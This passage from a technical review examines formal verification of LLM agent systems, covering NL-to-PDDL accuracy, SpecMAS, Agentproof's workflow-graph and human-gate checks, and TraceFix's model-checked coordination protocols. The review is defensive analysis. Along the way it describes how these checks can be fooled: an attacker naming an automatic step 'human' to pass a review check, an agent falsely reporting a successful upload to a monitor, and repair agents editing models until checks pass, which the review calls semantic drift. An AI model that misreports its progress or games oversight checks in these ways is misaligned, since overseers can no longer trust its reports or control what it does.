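The comparison catches errors that a planner misses. A planner could solve the problems described in 94.4 percent of GPT-4o's files, but roughly 70 percent of all its files were solvable and still wrong. LLMs often added object types to domains that don't use them, and accuracy rose considerably when the comparison ignored types, so some of these errors were not misunderstandings of the task.

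By 2026, the 24.8 percent figure was badly out of date for the strongest LLMs. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) applied the same equivalence check to about 60 *Planetarium* problems. The prompts contained no examples, and the LLMs could revise their work up to twice using feedback from a parser, a planner, a plan validator and an LLM critic.

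| LLM | Right meaning at first attempt | After any repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% |

With so few problems, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at the first attempt could easily be due to chance. The problems were also small. Across the two benchmarks that Rosa and colleagues used for this type of test, problems averaged about 18 initial and goal facts, whereas under 3 percent of the full *Planetarium* collection has 20 or fewer. The problems were not trivial, though, since GPT-4.1-mini failed most of them, and the improvement is far too large for size alone to explain.

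Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found similarly high scores when six LLMs translated less tidy language, in goals that video-game testers had written informally. All six were right more than 92 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at 96 percent. However, the models had to translate only the goals.

Small LLMs remain much weaker without fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues found that 76.3 percent of the files from Llama 3.1 8B parsed, but a planner could solve only 9.7 percent of those. Fine-tuning raised the solvable share to 80.1 percent. Published translation scores may therefore not apply if a developer swaps a large LLM for a cheaper one.

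Translations that involve time or quantities are harder to judge. On these problems, GPT-5.5's final files passed all of Rosa and colleagues' automatic checks 98.3 percent of the time but matched the reference file in only 6.7 percent of cases. The matching test is strict and rejects some correct alternatives, so 6.7 percent understates how often the files had the right meaning. The 98.3 percent figure probably overstates it. One of the automatic checks was the LLM critic, and when the researchers inspected 24 outputs by hand, they agreed with the critic on only 13. Of the 12 outputs the critic had accepted, 3 misrepresented the task. The real rate of correct translation could be almost anywhere between the two figures, which is a problem for anyone whose rules involve budgets or deadlines.

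None of these results directly measures the translations in the PlanBench experiment. There, the LLM had to write the actions as well as the initial facts and the goal, and Dantas and colleagues note that nobody has verified the meaning of the resulting models. The 95.89 percent accuracy doesn't show that the models are correct, since a wrong model can still give the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Ramani and colleagues saw several GPT-5 models that passed the check without fully capturing the plan's intent.

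An omission can also bias the verdict toward accepting or rejecting a plan, depending on what is left out. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem in which the LLM leaves out a road between two places, so no plan can deliver the package. In Ramani and colleagues' encoding, an omission like this would usually make a valid plan fail. That may be why GPT-5 wrongly rejected many more plans than it wrongly accepted, though nobody has classified its errors.

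An omitted precondition has the opposite effect. If the LLM omits the requirement that the disk be mounted before the backup, the backup always succeeds in the model. The added property about preconditions also passes, because it tests only the preconditions that the LLM wrote down.

### SpecMAS: correcting the model from counterexamples

*SpecMAS* (Agrawal, Ranade and colleagues, 2025) automates the correction of faulty models. The system turns a standard operating procedure, the written instructions for a process, into a NuSMV model. One LLM agent extracts the properties stated or implied in the procedure. If a property fails, a debugging agent uses the counterexample to edit the model, and this repeats until every property holds. Xia and colleagues use a similar loop to repair coordination logic between agents.

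Agrawal and colleagues say that this guarantees correctness by construction. It does guarantee that the final model satisfies the extracted properties, but a counterexample can arise because the LLM mistranslated the procedure, because it extracted the wrong property, or because the procedure itself is faulty. Editing the model is the right response only to a mistranslation.

Suppose the written procedure itself tells staff to upgrade the database without checking the disk. A check that every upgrade follows a backup will correctly fail. If the debugging agent then adds a step to the model that mounts the disk, the check will pass, but staff will keep following the old instructions. To avoid this, the system could require each edit to cite the sentence in the procedure that supports it, and send any unsupported edit to the person responsible for the procedure.

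## Agentproof: checking the workflow graph before deployment

SpecMAS and the PlanBench experiment both rely on an LLM to write the model, so the LLM's mistakes carry over into the verdict. Some agent systems can avoid this because the developer's code already lists the steps and the moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this workflow graph from the code and searches it for faults before the agent runs. One example is an email workflow with eight nodes. Describing it by hand for SPIN, an established model checker, takes about 60 lines, while Agentproof needs one function call.

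### From code to graph

Agentproof supports four frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. Each framework expresses the order of steps differently, so each needs its own extractor:

- **LangGraph:** developers add nodes and edges by name, and the extractor largely copies them.
- **CrewAI:** developers list tasks. The extractor creates a node for each task and links them in sequence, or through a manager if the developer chose a hierarchy.
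- **AutoGen:** developers put agents in a group chat. The extractor draws an edge from each agent to those that may speak next, which produces a loop if they take turns.
- **Google ADK:** developers nest agents inside sequential, parallel and loop containers, which the extractor flattens into a single graph.

The result always has the same form:

G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f)

- V is a finite set of nodes, and E is a set of directed edges between them.
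- κ_V gives each node one of eight kinds. The main ones are entry, exit, tool, LLM, router (a step that picks a branch) and human (a step where a person decides).
- κ_E labels each edge as direct, conditional, parallel or loop.
- T lists the tools that each tool node can call.
- v₀ is the entry and V_f is the set of exits.

A run is a path that starts at v₀ and follows edges, and the model allows every branch.

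### The six structural checks

| Check | The graph passes if |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | some path leads from the entry to each exit |
| Reverse reachability | every node that a run can reach has a path to an exit |
| Dead ends | every node except an exit has an outgoing edge |
| Router shape | every edge out of a router is conditional |
| Human gate | the graph contains a human node |
| Tool declaration | every tool node names at least one tool |

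In the email example, an agent classifies each message and sends it down an urgent or a normal branch. While changing the normal branch, a developer adds a drafting step and forgets to connect it to the send step. With eight nodes and seven edges, the graph could look like this:

```
start → classify → router → urgent_handler → send → end
                   router → normal_handler → draft_response
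```

Exit reachability passes because urgent messages can still reach the end. The dead-end check fails at draft_response, and Agentproof returns the path that leads there: start, classify, router, normal_handler, draft_response. Reverse reachability also fails, because searching backwards from the end finds every node except normal_handler and draft_response. A message that enters the normal branch can therefore never reach the end. Testing only urgent messages would not have revealed this problem. Adding an edge from draft_response to send fixes both failures.

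Reverse reachability also catches faults that the dead-end check misses. In one of Xavier and colleagues' workflows, several agents take turns brainstorming and nothing ends the discussion. Every agent has a successor, so there is no dead end, but no path leads to the exit. Passing the reachability check doesn't guarantee that a run will finish, since a reviewer may keep sending a draft back even though there is always a path to the exit.

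### A human somewhere or a human on every path

Suppose an agent deletes old customer records after a person has reviewed them. A developer later adds a shortcut for records that look like duplicates:

```
start → review → delete → end
start → delete
```

The graph passes the human-gate check because the review step is a human node, and it also passes the other five checks. But it sends duplicates to deletion without human review.

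Agentproof has an optional, stricter check for this, called human-gate coverage. The developer names the sensitive tools, and Agentproof removes every human node from the graph and searches again from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, the check fails because some path avoids human review. Here, removing the review step leaves start → delete → end, so the check fails and returns the path start → delete. Without the shortcut, removing the review step would make deletion unreachable, and the check would pass.

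The quick-start example for the published Agentproof package sets `require_human=True`, which only requires a human node somewhere in the graph. A developer who copies it could wrongly assume that every dangerous action now needs approval.

Even the coverage check shows only that a run passes through a human step, not that the person approved the action. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, documents an approval pattern in which the program receives the person's answer as true or false and then decides what to do. If a programmer swaps the two outcomes, an agent that deletes records will delete the ones the reviewer wanted to keep, and the graph will look the same as before.

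### Searching the graph and a policy together

Agentproof provides a small language for writing seven forms of rules about the order of events. It compiles each rule into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one event at a time. The current state and the event determine the next state. If the run breaks the rule, the automaton enters a single violation state and never leaves it.

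An automaton for "approval before deletion" needs three states:

| Current state | After approval | After deletion | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Agentproof searches pairs of a node and an automaton state, starting from the entry node and the automaton's initial state. At each node, it feeds the node's event to the automaton, then follows every outgoing edge with the updated state. A tool node's event is the tool's name. In this example, the human node's event counts as approval.

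On the graph with the shortcut, the search goes as follows:

| Node | State on arrival | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | Waiting | entry | Waiting |
| review | Waiting | approval | Approved |
| delete | Waiting | deletion | Violated |

The third row comes from the shortcut, and Agentproof returns start → delete as the offending path. The search must track pairs of node and state because a run can reach the delete node with or without approval. If it recorded only visited nodes, it could reach delete with approval first and never examine the case without approval. Four nodes and three states give at most 12 pairs, so the search always ends, even in a graph with loops.

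However, Agentproof's rule language can't express this particular rule. It has no operators for the past, and it allows "not" only in rules that forbid an event altogether. The closest of the published policies concerns software deployment:

```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

This puts the approval after the deployment. "Approval eventually follows" is also a liveness property, and a violation state can detect only safety violations. Agentproof therefore gives the rule a deadline and reports a violation if a second deployment happens before the approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval still passes.

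To require approval before deletion, a developer has to use the coverage check or write the automaton by hand. But under the coverage check, a single review covers every deletion after it. If the developer removes the shortcut and adds a loop so that the agent can delete several records in a row, the path start → review → delete → delete passes, though the person may have seen only the first record.

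The odd deadline is useful here because it makes a rule of the form "deletion, then eventually review" fail on this path, where the second deletion happens with no review since the first. The coverage check guarantees a review before the first deletion, and the rule guarantees one between any two deletions, so together they ensure that every deletion has its own review. Xavier and colleagues don't propose this combination, but its guarantee follows from their definitions.

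### What the evaluation measured

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, modelled on common patterns and known mistakes. Six were for LangGraph and four for each of the other frameworks.

| Problem | Workflows affected |
|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 |
| Unreachable exit | 1 |
| Unconditional edges out of a router | 1 |
| Tool node with no declared tool | 1 |
| No human node | 10 |

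Five of the 18 workflows had a structural defect (reported as 27 percent), and ten failed the human-gate check (reported as 55 percent). The researchers planted the structural defects themselves, so the result shows that the checks find the defects they are meant to find. Xavier and colleagues warn that the percentages don't indicate how common such defects are in production.

The researchers considered one of the ten failures behind the 55 percent figure a false alarm, because the task was too low-risk to need human oversight. They report a precision of 0.75 for this check, which with one false alarm implies only three clear violations. The other six must be cases they classed as arguable.

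A comparison with random testing is more informative. The researchers wrote 15 policies and generated ten random runs of each of the 18 workflows. The combined search of graph and automaton found all the forbidden tool calls and missing follow-up steps in these runs. It also found a missing review after a drafted email, on a path that none of the runs had taken. Exhaustive search is meant to find this sort of fault, but one extra fault in 18 small workflows is modest evidence of its advantage over random testing.

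Speed is unlikely to be a problem. On artificial graphs, the structural checks took about 4 milliseconds for 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds for 5,000. These timings exclude the search with automata, but that search covered at most 24 pairs in any of the 18 workflows.

In 27 test cases, the extractors found every node and edge and added no spurious ones. The tests used stubs, simplified stand-ins for the frameworks' real objects, so they show that the extractors handle the expected patterns, but not how they handle the code developers actually write. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty grade, "Very Low", to the evidence that static checks find structural defects in under a second, because it comes from this one study.

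### Paths that the data rule out

Agentproof ignores the conditions on edges, so it also explores paths that no run can take. Suppose a refund workflow has two routers. The first sends refunds above $500 to a person for review and lets smaller ones skip the review. The second, later in the workflow, pays refunds above $500 by bank transfer and smaller ones as store credit. No refund can be below $500 at the first router and above it at the second, but the graph contains a path that skips the review and ends in a bank transfer, so the coverage check reports a fault that can't occur.

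Covering every path produces false alarms of this kind, and Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often they occur. A developer can tell Agentproof to ignore a node, but if someone later lowers the threshold for bank transfers to $300, the impossible path becomes possible and the warning is still switched off.

### When the extracted graph is wrong

Mistakes in the extracted graph can hide real faults. An edge that the program doesn't have could make a dead end look connected, and a missing edge could conceal a path that avoids human review. LangChain's *How to combine control flow and state updates with Command* shows a LangGraph program whose nodes choose their successor while they run, with no edges declared between them. LangGraph can draw these moves only because the programmer lists the possible successors in a type annotation. If the annotation is missing or out of date, an extractor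 that relies on it could miss a move that the program makes.

Agentproof can also misclassify nodes. In LangGraph, it recognises a human step by default by the word "human" in its name. It therefore takes a step called "manager_approval" for an LLM call, so a well-guarded workflow can fail the check. More dangerously, the same rule would count "humanize_reply", a step in which an LLM makes a message sound less stiff, as human review.

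Xavier and colleagues also want Agentproof to stop malicious changes. They suggest running it automatically before each deployment, so that someone who can edit the workflow but not the checker can't add a path around an approval step. But an attacker could defeat the name rule by giving an automatic step the right name. The researchers haven't tested Agentproof against graphs designed to fool it.

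Xavier and colleagues plan to replace the name rule with a search for two LangGraph settings that pause a run before or after a chosen node. This would probably help less than they expect, because LangChain now advises against using these settings for human approval and presents them as debugging aids. It recommends the `interrupt` function instead, which can be called anywhere inside a node or a tool and can depend on a condition. A workflow built this way may have no human node, so Agentproof would have to read the code inside each node to find the approval, which they list as another option.

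Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, take an approach that fits such code better. Their program analyses source code written for five frameworks, and they evaluated it on 5,399 real agent programs. In one example, approval is a setting on an email tool, and an argument in the line that creates an agent lets it hand work to another. Their graph represents an approval setting as a separate node between the agent and the tool the setting protects. They used these graphs to find 238 cases in which untrusted input might reach a powerful tool through an agent's prompt. The work suggests that extracting graphs from real code is feasible but requires much more knowledge of each framework than copying nodes and edges does.

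### Behaviour that the graph doesn't contain

Some frameworks let a program add agents or change the allowed moves during a run. The check covers only the original graph, so the developer has to run it again after each change or forbid changes. *GraphFlow* avoids most of the problem by having the agent choose an approved workflow and fill in its parameters. The agent may propose a limited edit, but the new version has to pass mechanical checks before it is added to the approved collection.

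Many agents have hardly any graph to check. A typical design has one LLM node and one tool node, and the run alternates between them until the LLM ends it. If the tool node can both search and delete records, the graph doesn't restrict the order of those actions. Dantas and colleagues consider this a basic limit of static checks, since most deployed agents choose their steps as they run.

Agentproof can miss violations that span parallel branches. It defines a run as a single path, but two branches of a real workflow can be active at once. Suppose each branch deletes one record, and the rule requires a review between any two deletions. No single path contains both deletions, so the search finds no violation, even though the real system deletes two records in a row. Agentproof also can't detect a deadlock between concurrent agents, because that would require a model of how their steps interleave.

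Finally, the graph does not represent the content of an LLM's output. A person may approve deleting record 17, and the LLM may then pass record 71 to the tool. The run follows an allowed path and includes the required review, so every check passes. A rule that compares the two record numbers would need variables for call arguments, as in *Soteria*.

AgentVerify, another system from 2026, covers a somewhat wider range of behaviour than Agentproof. According to Dantas and colleagues, it treats the LLM as a free choice inside a finite-state model and checks LTL rules about memory, tool calls, packaged skills and points where a person must be involved. It evaluates memory rules explicitly, whereas Agentproof covers them only in part. But Dantas and colleagues place AgentVerify among the studies with a high risk of bias, a group that includes early papers with thin, single-domain evaluations and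 claims of effectiveness without figures. Its broader scope is a reason to study it further, but does not yet show that it catches more faults than Agentproof.

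## TraceFix: repairing coordination logic from counterexamples

Agentproof treats a run as a single path, so it can't find a deadlock between agents that work at the same time. *TraceFix*, which Xia and colleagues published in May 2026, can find such deadlocks. An LLM designs the rules by which several agents share locks and exchange messages. The model checker TLC then searches every order in which the agents could act, and an LLM repairs each fault that TLC finds. The agents receive the checked rules as prompts and might not follow them, so the running system can still fail in ways that TLC ruled out for the design.

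### From a task description to a checked protocol

The pipeline has six stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the task description and writes a topology, which lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels between them.
2. It writes each agent's coordination logic as a process in PlusCal.
3. TLC searches the resulting model for violations of four properties.
4. If TLC finds a violation, a repair agent reads the counterexample and edits the processes. The search and repair repeat until TLC finds nothing wrong.
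5. TraceFix copies each verified process word for word into that agent's system prompt, the standing instructions an LLM receives before it starts work.
6. While the agents run, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the topology doesn't allow.

Xia and colleagues publish part of the topology for a drug-discovery task. It represents a mass spectrometer as a lock, so only one agent can use it at a time, and the biological samples as a counter that starts at eight. Each channel runs in one direction and accepts only certain message labels. For example, the chemist can send the formulation scientist only "compound" or "retry_compound" messages. Repairs may change the processes but must keep to the topology.

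Lamport (2009), in *The PlusCal Algorithm Language*, presents PlusCal as a replacement for pseudo-code, the informal notation that programmers use to sketch algorithms. PlusCal reads much like pseudo-code, but a program can translate it into TLA+ for TLC to search. The programmer places labels in each process, and everything from one label to the next happens as a single step. Other agents can act between steps but not during one. According to the online guide Learn TLA+, a step that contains an `await` condition can run only when that condition is true. For instance, a step that receives a message waits until the channel contains one.

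Labels that are too far apart can hide faults. Suppose two processes each add one to a shared number. If the whole addition is one step, the total is always right. *2-Process Algorithm* splits it into a step that reads the number and a step that writes the new value, which is closer to how a real program works. Both processes can then read the old number before either writes, so one addition is lost.

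TLC checks four properties of each TraceFix protocol:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | No two agents ever hold the same lock |
| Deadlock freedom | Unless every agent has finished, at least one can take a step |
| No orphan locks | When all agents have finished, none still holds a lock |
| Drained channels | When all agents have finished, no channel contains an unread message |

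All four are safety properties. The search also limits the number of waiting messages, normally to three per channel. To see whether this limit hides faults, the researchers reran the five hard tasks with the most channels at limits of three, five and seven. Four passed at every limit and the fifth always ran out of time, so the higher limits revealed no new faults. Still, a clean result covers only runs within the limit used, and the researchers don't claim that three is enough for every protocol. A protocol whose logic depends on a full queue could behave differently at a higher limit.

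### An editor who finishes too early

Suppose two writers, A and B, work with an editor. Each writer sends a draft, waits for a receipt and then uploads the draft to a website. If the upload fails because the draft is too long, the writer shortens it and sends the editor the new version. An LLM designing this protocol might assume that two writers means two drafts:

```
Editor:
e1: while (count < 2) {
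      receive a draft from A or B;
      send that writer a receipt;
      count := count + 1;
    }

Each writer:
w1: send a draft;
w2: receive a receipt;
w3: either finish;     \* the upload worked
    or goto w1;        \* the upload failed
```

The protocol works whenever both uploads succeed the first time. The shortest run that gets stuck has ten steps:

| Step | Event | Drafts counted |
|---|---|---|
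| 1 | A sends a draft | 0 |
| 2 | The editor reads it and sends a receipt | 1 |
| 3 | B sends a draft | 1 |
| 4 | The editor reads it and sends a receipt | 2 |
| 5 | The editor finishes | 2 |
| 6 | B receives its receipt | 2 |
| 7 | B's upload works, and B finishes | 2 |
| 8 | A receives its receipt | 2 |
| 9 | A's upload fails | 2 |
| 10 | A sends a shorter draft | 2 |

A is now waiting for a receipt from an editor that has left. No agent can move and A hasn't finished, so TLC reports a deadlock. If the writers didn't wait for receipts, A could finish with its last draft unread, which would break the rule about drained channels. In another ten-step run, the editor counts two drafts from A and leaves before B has sent anything.

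Raising the count to three would make things worse, because the editor would wait for a third draft whenever both uploads worked the first time. A proper repair stops counting drafts and has each writer announce that it has finished:

```
Editor:
e1: while (A or B has not reported "done") {
      receive a message from A or B;
      if it is a draft, send that writer a receipt;
      if it is "done", record that the writer has finished;
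    }

Each writer:
w1: send a draft;
w2: receive a receipt;
w3: either send "done";    \* the upload worked
    or goto w1;            \* the upload failed
```

Each writer sends "done" last, and channels deliver messages in order. Once the editor has read "done" from both writers, it has read every draft, and no more can arrive. All four properties hold no matter how many uploads fail.

The same fault appeared on a larger scale in a TraceFix task called 3H, in which seven agents write a survey paper using 6 locks and 17 channels. Four researchers each cover a subtopic and work with a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor-in-chief. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The analyst had handled one request from each researcher and finished. The reviewer then asked researcher D for a revision, so D sent the analyst new data, which went unread. D waited for figures from the analyst, the reviewer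 waited for D, and the editor waited for the reviewer.

The repair agent replaced the analyst's fixed count with a completion flag for each researcher. A later run of TLC showed that the reviewer could also leave too early, and a similar change fixed that. After the repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

### Which protocols needed repair

The benchmark has 48 tasks, covering 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty. Xia and colleagues found that 30 tasks passed at the first attempt and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Of the 16 easy tasks, 14 passed at the first attempt, compared with only 4 of the 16 hard ones. Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average. TLC took less than a minute on every task.

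The researchers made 29 repair attempts in total:

| Reason for the repair | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Deadlock | 20 |
| TLC ran out of time | 5 |
| PlusCal syntax error | 3 |
| Unread message at the end | 1 |

Six of the deadlocks came from a coordinating agent that left too early. Another seven came from where the LLM had placed its labels. An agent that can receive a message from either A or B needs to wait for both at once. If each "receive" has its own label inside the either/or choice, the agent commits to one sender before checking for a message. It may commit to A, which has nothing to send, and ignore B's message forever. The repair moves the receiving into the same step as the choice, so the agent can pick only a branch whose message has arrived. The repaired model describes the real agent only if that agent has a tool that can wait on several channels at once.

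All nine tasks with locks but no channels passed at the first attempt, including a seven-agent version of the dining philosophers problem. In this puzzle, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork first, nobody can eat. Claude avoided this by setting a fixed order for taking the forks, the same repair as in the two-lock example.

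Agents that choose for themselves do much worse on this puzzle. *DPBench* (2026) had five agents act at the same time without communicating and measured deadlock rates from 25 percent for GPT-5.2 to 90 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiments used different LLMs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that designing the rules for all agents in advance helps even before any model checking.

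Developers can also avoid the repair loop. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a language in which a developer writes one chart of all the messages, and a program derives each agent's part from it. The derivation guarantees that message passing can't deadlock. But the developer has to write the chart, whereas TraceFix starts from an ordinary task description.

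### Repairs that remove needed behaviour

When TLC times out, it returns no counterexample, so TraceFix's repair agent has no faulty step to correct. It has to make the model smaller instead, either by lowering the queue limit or by simplifying how agents in the model retry a failed action. The real agents keep their full retry behaviour.

Suppose the repair agent in the editor example removes the branch for a failed upload from the original, faulty protocol. In the model, each writer now sends exactly one draft, the editor reads both, and everyone finishes. TLC finds no violations, but real uploads still fail and the real system still deadlocks. The running system no longer conforms to the model, so TLC's result doesn't apply to it.

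Xia and colleagues call this semantic drift and acknowledge that it weakens their results on tasks where TLC timed out. All five timeouts occurred on hard tasks with retry loops. The task that timed out in the test of queue limits is probably an example of semantic drift. It exceeded five minutes at every limit, although TLC had finished every task in the main experiment within one minute. The researchers attribute the difference to some hard tasks needing a lower limit or simpler retries, which suggests that the version that passed had been reduced.

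A repair that removes a deadlock can also remove a safeguard. In one rejected protocol, a developer agent locked a code repository and then a build server, while a build agent locked them in the opposite order. The repair had the developer lock only the repository and the build agent lock only the server. This removes the circular wait, but the developer may now be able to change the code during a build.

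The published code for this repair is simplified, so the full protocol may prevent such changes in another way. If it doesn't, checking the four properties would not reveal the problem. The designer would have to add a rule that nobody changes the repository during a build, which TLC could then check. The four properties describe orderly coordination and leave out the purpose of the task, so a protocol in which every agent finishes immediately would pass them all.

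### How agents performed with the protocols

Xia and colleagues then had LLM agents carry out all 48 tasks in simulations. They compared four ways of running them:

- **Topology-monitored:** agents have the verified protocol in their prompts, and the monitor rejects messages and lock requests outside the topology.
- **Mediator-enforced:** a central program handles all locks and messages for the agents and prevents coordination violations by design.
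- **Prompt-only:** agents have the same tools and prompts based on the protocol, but the monitor checks only that a requested tool exists.
- **Chat-only:** agents talk in a shared chat room, with no locks, coordination tools or protocol.

They tried each with two LLMs, GPT-5 mini and the smaller GPT-5 nano. There were three levels of deliberately introduced faults and three repetitions, making 3,456 runs in total. The results for GPT-5 mini come from 432 runs of each type:

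| Architecture | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology-monitored | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt-only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator-enforced | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat-only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting without getting anywhere. The table combines livelocks with deadlocks.

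The mediator had the fewest runs that ended in deadlock or livelock because agents couldn't take locks out of turn or send messages at the wrong time. But it met every objective in only 44.7 percent of runs. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator can't adapt when a tool fails unexpectedly, so it leaves work unfinished. The figures fit this explanation. At least half of all mediated runs missed an objective without ending in deadlock or livelock, and the average run still met 78.4 percent of its objectives. Xia and colleagues claim on the project page that the topology monitor matches or exceeds the alternatives on every metric, but the mediator has a lower rate of deadlock and livelock.

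Every architecture performed worse with the weaker GPT-5 nano than with GPT-5 mini. Average completion fell by about 15 percentage points for each of the two architectures that enforced the topology or the whole protocol, and by 30 to 36 points for prompt-only and chat-only. GPT-5 nano also made more invalid requests. The topology monitor rejected more than five per run, compared with about three for GPT-5 mini.

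The comparison with chat-only agents provides little evidence about the effect of formal verification, because those agents lacked locks as well as a protocol. 61.2 percent of their tool calls ran into a resource that another agent was already using, so even a simple lock service might have helped a great deal.

### Separating the monitor from the verification

Prompt-only agents also receive instructions derived from the verified protocol, so the fall in stuck runs from 21.1 to 8.8 percent measures the effect of the monitor. To measure the effect of verification, we need to compare protocols that passed TLC with ones that didn't, using the same monitor.

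Xia and colleagues made this comparison on 15 tasks, with 135 runs of each version. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1 percent of runs with the rejected protocols and 14.1 percent with the verified ones, while average completion rose from 72.6 to 82.1 percent. The difference was smallest when nothing went wrong and largest when the researchers introduced faults. We would expect this pattern if TLC had mainly found problems in how agents recover from failures.

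This is the best evidence that the model checker improves the running system, though 270 runs of 15 tasks are weaker evidence than 270 independent tasks would be. It also doesn't measure the average benefit across the benchmark, because 30 of the 48 tasks passed at once and needed no repair. If the 17-point reduction applied to each of the 18 tasks that needed repair, checking would reduce deadlock and livelock by about 6 points across all 48.

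One of the 15 tasks, in which several developers add features to shared code, shows why testing is a poor substitute for TLC. The rejected protocol contained the circular wait between the repository and the build server, as well as a reviewer who left after three approvals. The agents still avoided deadlock and livelock in all nine runs. The protocol's defects led to missed objectives instead. Completion was 100 percent without introduced faults, 79.2 percent with one and 70.8 percent with two. The verified protocol reached 100 percent in all three conditions.

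### Why verified protocols still deadlock

The correct order of steps appears only in the agent's prompt, and the monitor doesn't enforce it. For each request, the monitor checks whether the agent may use that channel, message label or lock at all, and it prevents two agents from holding the same lock.

In the repaired editor protocol, a writer may send drafts and "done" messages. Suppose A's upload fails and A mistakenly sends "done" before sending a shorter draft. B has already finished, so the editor reads A's message and leaves, and A waits forever for a receipt. The monitor rejects nothing because every message uses an allowed channel and label. Agents can also get stuck without the monitor rejecting anything if one of them is allowed to use two locks but takes them in the wrong order.

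*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that an LLM follows a prompted rule only with some probability, which is often good enough for a three-step recipe but not for a long list of rules. A monitored TraceFix run with GPT-5 mini averages 62 tool calls. If the agents got each call right 99.5 percent of the time, and mistakes were independent, about 27 percent of runs would contain at least one mistake. Most mistakes might be harmless, but a single misplaced message can make a correct protocol fail.

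Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8 percent of stuck runs to this gap. That is probably too strong. Even with the mediator, which prevents coordination violations by design, the rate was 4.5 percent, so some deadlocks or livelocks must have another cause.

### Enforcing the order of steps

The researchers next propose giving each agent a program counter, which records its current position in the protocol. The monitor would accept a request only if the protocol allows it at that position, then move the counter forward. A writer at w1 could only send a draft, and a writer at w2 could only receive a receipt. After sending "done", a writer could send nothing else.

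This would close much of the gap, but the monitor would also need to see the results of the agents' other tools. At w3, the right message depends on whether the upload worked. If the monitor relied on what the writer told it, the writer could report success after a failed upload and finish without breaking any rule the monitor enforces. The system in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) deals with a similar problem by recording progress outside the prompt. It marks a step as done only when it finds a valid receipt, such as a tool output with the current work-order number, and ignores an LLM's claim that it has finished.

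The monitor also can't make an agent take a required step. If a writer uploads its draft and then stops without sending "done", the editor waits forever, and the monitor has no request to reject. A practical system would also need to remind the writer of the missing step, or have ordinary code send "done" after a successful upload.

Nobody has tested the proposal on TraceFix's tasks, but there is evidence from a single-agent setting. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a library that offers an LLM only the tools allowed at its current position. Sikaroudi tested it on 50 airline-booking tasks in which the agent had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, while simulated customers pushed it to skip this step. With GPT-4.1, an ordinary agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and the agent with restricted tools made none. The zero follows from the design, because the same test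 for "yes" unlocks the tools and counts violations. The completion counts are more informative. The restricted agent completed 22 tasks and the ordinary one 20, so enforcement did not clearly reduce task completion.

An earlier test with Claude Haiku 5.5 may help explain the mediator's poor completion rate. The restricted agent completed 105 of 128 runs, against 112 for the ordinary agent. Sikaroudi found that in 11 of the 13 runs that only the ordinary agent completed, the restricted agent had given up and transferred a customer who kept refusing to say "yes". He then told the agent to explain what it needed and ask again, and it did so in the later test. But he had also switched the LLM to GPT-4.1, so we can't tell how much the instruction helped. Still, a mediator could probably complete more TraceFix tasks if its agents had better ways to respond when a tool fails.

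*XFlow* (2026) takes enforcement further by compiling the whole protocol into a program that controls both tool access and changes to shared state. This leaves less for an LLM to get wrong, but the protocol has to include every recovery step the agents might need.

### Loops without an end

TraceFix checks no liveness properties, since a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft again and again. A protocol can therefore pass TLC's checks even if its agents never achieve anything. For example, a builder might keep asking whether a library is ready while another agent keeps answering "not yet" because nobody has the job of preparing it. Someone can always act, so there's no deadlock. The rules about orphan locks and unread messages also hold, because they apply only when all agents have finished, which never happens here.

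A more careful liveness property could catch this fault without banning retries. For the repaired editor protocol, we could write

(F G ¬failed) → F finished

where "failed" means that an upload has just failed and "finished" means that all three agents are done. If uploads eventually stop failing, the run must end. The repaired protocol satisfies this as long as every agent that can keep moving eventually does. PlusCal has a keyword, `fair`, for that assumption, as *A Simple Example* explains. Someone would have to decide for each protocol which events may reasonably continue forever.

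A simpler option is to require that a path to the end always exists. The reviewer's loop passes this test because the reviewer can always approve, but the builder's loop fails. Agentproof checks something similar for workflow graphs, and Sikaroudi's library checks it for a single agent's protocol. TraceFix could adopt this, but it would need a search beyond its current four checks, because LTL describes what happens on each run and can't express that another path exists.

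### The benchmark and later use

Xia and colleagues wrote the tasks, the simulated tools and TraceFix itself. They chose tasks where agents must share things they can't each have a copy of, such as laboratory instruments and build servers. This is a fair test of coordination, but many real systems avoid the problem. Coding agents, for example, can often work on separate copies of the files and merge their changes later. We can therefore learn little from the results about how often a typical group of agents would need a protocol like this.

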